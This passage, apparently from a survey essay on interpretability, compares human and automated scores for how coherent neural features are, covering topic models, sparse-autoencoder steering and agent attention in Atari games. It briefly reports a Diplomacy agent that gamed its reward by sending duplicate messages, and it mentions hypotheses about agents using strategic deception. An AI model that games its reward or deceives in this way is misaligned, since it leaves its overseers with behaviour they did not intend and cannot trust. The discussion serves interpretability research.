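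Hoyle and colleagues also estimated how often an automated score would show a difference between two models that human judgement did not support. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated each set as a model, and compared the automated results with the human ones. Even with the best automated scores, about a fifth of the significant differences did not correspond to any meaningful difference in human judgement. With NPMI, the share was about 30% to 50%. Researchers who use such a score to compare training methods for agents could also find differences that people would not.

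### Interpretability scores and control

A feature's score might also predict how well researchers can use the feature to control a model. Li and colleagues found only weak correlations between coherence and causal role in a small language model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related question on three larger language models. They trained 90 autoencoders with five designs and six sparsity levels, and scored their interpretability with the usual describe-and-predict procedure.

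They then steered each language model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it wrote. Another language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the feature's concept ($C$), followed the instructions ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which is low if any one of the ratings is low. Text that repeats "cake" endlessly would express the concept but get a poor score.

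Wang and colleagues checked, for every pair of autoencoders, whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in which it did minus the share in which it didn't, was 0.30, so the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs. Tau was highest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and near zero or slightly negative among the least sparse.

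Selecting the features that most changed the language model's confidence in its next word roughly doubled the steering scores. Interpretability was almost uncorrelated with this improvement (tau of −0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability may be irrelevant, or even a drawback, among the features that steer best. But they measured improvement as a percentage of each autoencoder's original score. An autoencoder that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 improves by 100% and still steers better. More interpretable autoencoders tended to start with higher scores, so this measure put them at a disadvantage.

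Both scores also came from language models and applied to whole autoencoders. Chanin found that the same kind of interpretability score couldn't distinguish similar autoencoders, so noise may account for part of the weak relation. The results still give researchers little reason to assume that the clearest feature will be best for changing an agent's behaviour, so they have to test that directly, as in the Sokoban experiments.

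### Looking where people look

Another possible standard is whether an agent attends to the same parts of the screen as a person. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, tested this on six Atari games. They trained a network to predict where a person would look, using eye-tracking data from expert players who had played slowly enough to examine each frame. This gave them a human attention map even for situations that only the agents had encountered.

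For the agents, they blurred one small part of the image at a time and measured how much the network's last hidden activations changed:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert h(I) - h(\Phi(I,i,j)) \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $I$ is the image, $\Phi(I,i,j)$ is the image blurred around position $(i,j)$, and $h$ gives the activations. A large value means the network's output depends on what is at that position. Maps from agents trained with different random seeds correlated at 0.92, so the measurement is reliable.

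The correlation between agent and human attention maps rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards. Within a training run, this similarity also rose and fell with the game score (average correlation 0.81). Human-like attention is therefore a good sign that an agent is learning to play. But like the percentage of unseen levels completed in CoinRun, it may track the agent's skill without measuring how well people can understand the agent's features.

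Just before the agents lost a life, their attention was less like a person's than usual in Montezuma's Revenge, but more like a person's in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In one example from Montezuma's Revenge, the agent overlooked an enemy, while one Ms. Pac-Man agent attended to a ghost as a human would and then ran into it. Guo and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to separate mistakes of perception from mistakes of decision. That is a reasonable use, but an agent can attend to a ghost without having any single feature that a person would recognise as "ghost".

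An agent can also have clear features for things that people don't look at. Agents trained to weight distant rewards heavily attended to the number of lives left in Breakout, which people rarely looked at because they could remember it. The CoinRun agent has to read its speed from the velocity square, while a person can see the character moving. A score based on human gaze would penalise both agents for attending to information that is easy to name and useful in the game.

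Guo and colleagues partly allow for this with a second measure, which penalises an agent mainly for ignoring places where people look and very little for attending to other places. Similarity to human attention is a useful check on what an agent notices, but it is a poor substitute for a coherence score because it still measures where the agent's information comes from, not what its features mean.

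### Why the scores come apart

People tend to give good ratings to descriptions that fit a familiar story. The instructions in the Diplomacy study gave increasing use of "strategic deception" as an example of a helpful hypothesis. In the second user study, accuracy with a very similar hypothesis about increasing deception was 23 points below the baseline. People may have trouble recognising deception in a short passage without knowing what the agent does next. A hypothesis such as "divides the map into your area and my area" is less dramatic but much easier to check.

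Unfamiliar material has the opposite effect. Hoyle and colleagues found that people knew the words in over 90% of cases for two of the topic models, but in only 70% for the model that scored highest on NPMI. One topic, made up of abbreviations from company reports such as "qtr" and "otc", had an excellent NPMI of 0.56 but an average human rating of only 1.6 out of 3. An accountant might have rated it much higher. When the researchers removed answers from people who didn't know the words, the model with the highest NPMI did better, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

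Automated scores depend on what their labels, encoders or reference texts contain. NPMI measures whether words occur close together, so a topic containing "city", "mayor" and "governor" scored only 0.09, even though everyone found the intruder in it. NPMI can also be high for words that occur together but don't mean the same thing. Similarly, a score based on which situations occur together could rate a CoinRun feature for "coin or long wall" highly coherent.

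The gap between human and automated scores usually grows when researchers select features by automated score. Suppose both scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.50. A feature two standard deviations above average on the automated score will then be, on average, one standard deviation above average on the human score. Among the top tenth of features by automated score, the correlation falls to about 0.23. An automated score can therefore separate good features from bad ones reasonably well but help little in choosing among the best.

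Training a network to raise the score can do more damage, because training can also create features that exploit the score's weaknesses. Hoyle and colleagues suspect that neural topic models may already do something like this, since their word representations are closely related to the statistics behind NPMI. Zimmermann and colleagues would like a version of their score that can be used to train networks. In one of their training runs, the score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. They think the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaced them with more complex ones. Training on the score could therefore reward an agent for keeping simple detectors that are easy to recognise but not good enough to play the game.

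### Choosing the standard

The case for human judgement is that interpretability is about what people can understand. When people who know the game consistently find a feature meaningless, a high automated score isn't a good reason to overrule them. Hoyle and colleagues add that the raters should be the people who will use the results, since coherence depends on what the reader knows. For an agent, those are developers or auditors, not necessarily crowd workers. But ratings can reflect a feature's appeal more than its meaning, and the CoinRun raters often disagreed when they compared similar agents.

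Automated scoring scales much better than human scoring. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that having people test the 70 million units they scored would cost more than a billion dollars. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, one run on 400 neurons involved about 280,000 separate word ratings, which would take about ten minutes at the reported typical speed with eight requests running at a time. A program can also apply the same rule to every agent, and in a game researchers can check its answers against the actual game state. For a concept such as "a coin is on the screen", the game state is a better standard than a human rater or a language model.

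For many purposes, the best test of an explanation is what people can do with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* measures how much an explanation raises people's chance of correctly predicting a model's behaviour, and it defines a similar measure for how often people succeed in fixing a model's errors. Appealing but useless descriptions score poorly on these measures, but the measures are expensive and specific to one task, as the short passages in the Diplomacy study show. For example, a feature that doesn't help anyone predict an agent's next move might still help an engineer find out why the agent mistakes a wall for a coin.

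The methods can also complement one another. In the Diplomacy study, an autoencoder feature pointed the researchers to duplicate messages, which the agent had learned to send because each message earned a small reward. While reading the transcripts that the feature had helped them select, the researchers noticed that the agent had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A text search then confirmed both patterns and measured how often they occurred.

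Researchers could directly compare human and automated scores for game-playing agents. They could draw 200 features at random from several CoinRun agents, without first filtering them by any score. Five trained raters would judge the coherence of each feature from examples across its whole range of activity, and programs would compute several automated scores from the same examples. Other participants would use descriptions of the features to predict what the agent does in new levels. If the researchers published every score for every feature, others could calculate the correlations within each agent, correct them for noise, and see which automated scores predict how well participants anticipate the agent's behavior and which predict only the raters' judgments of coherence.
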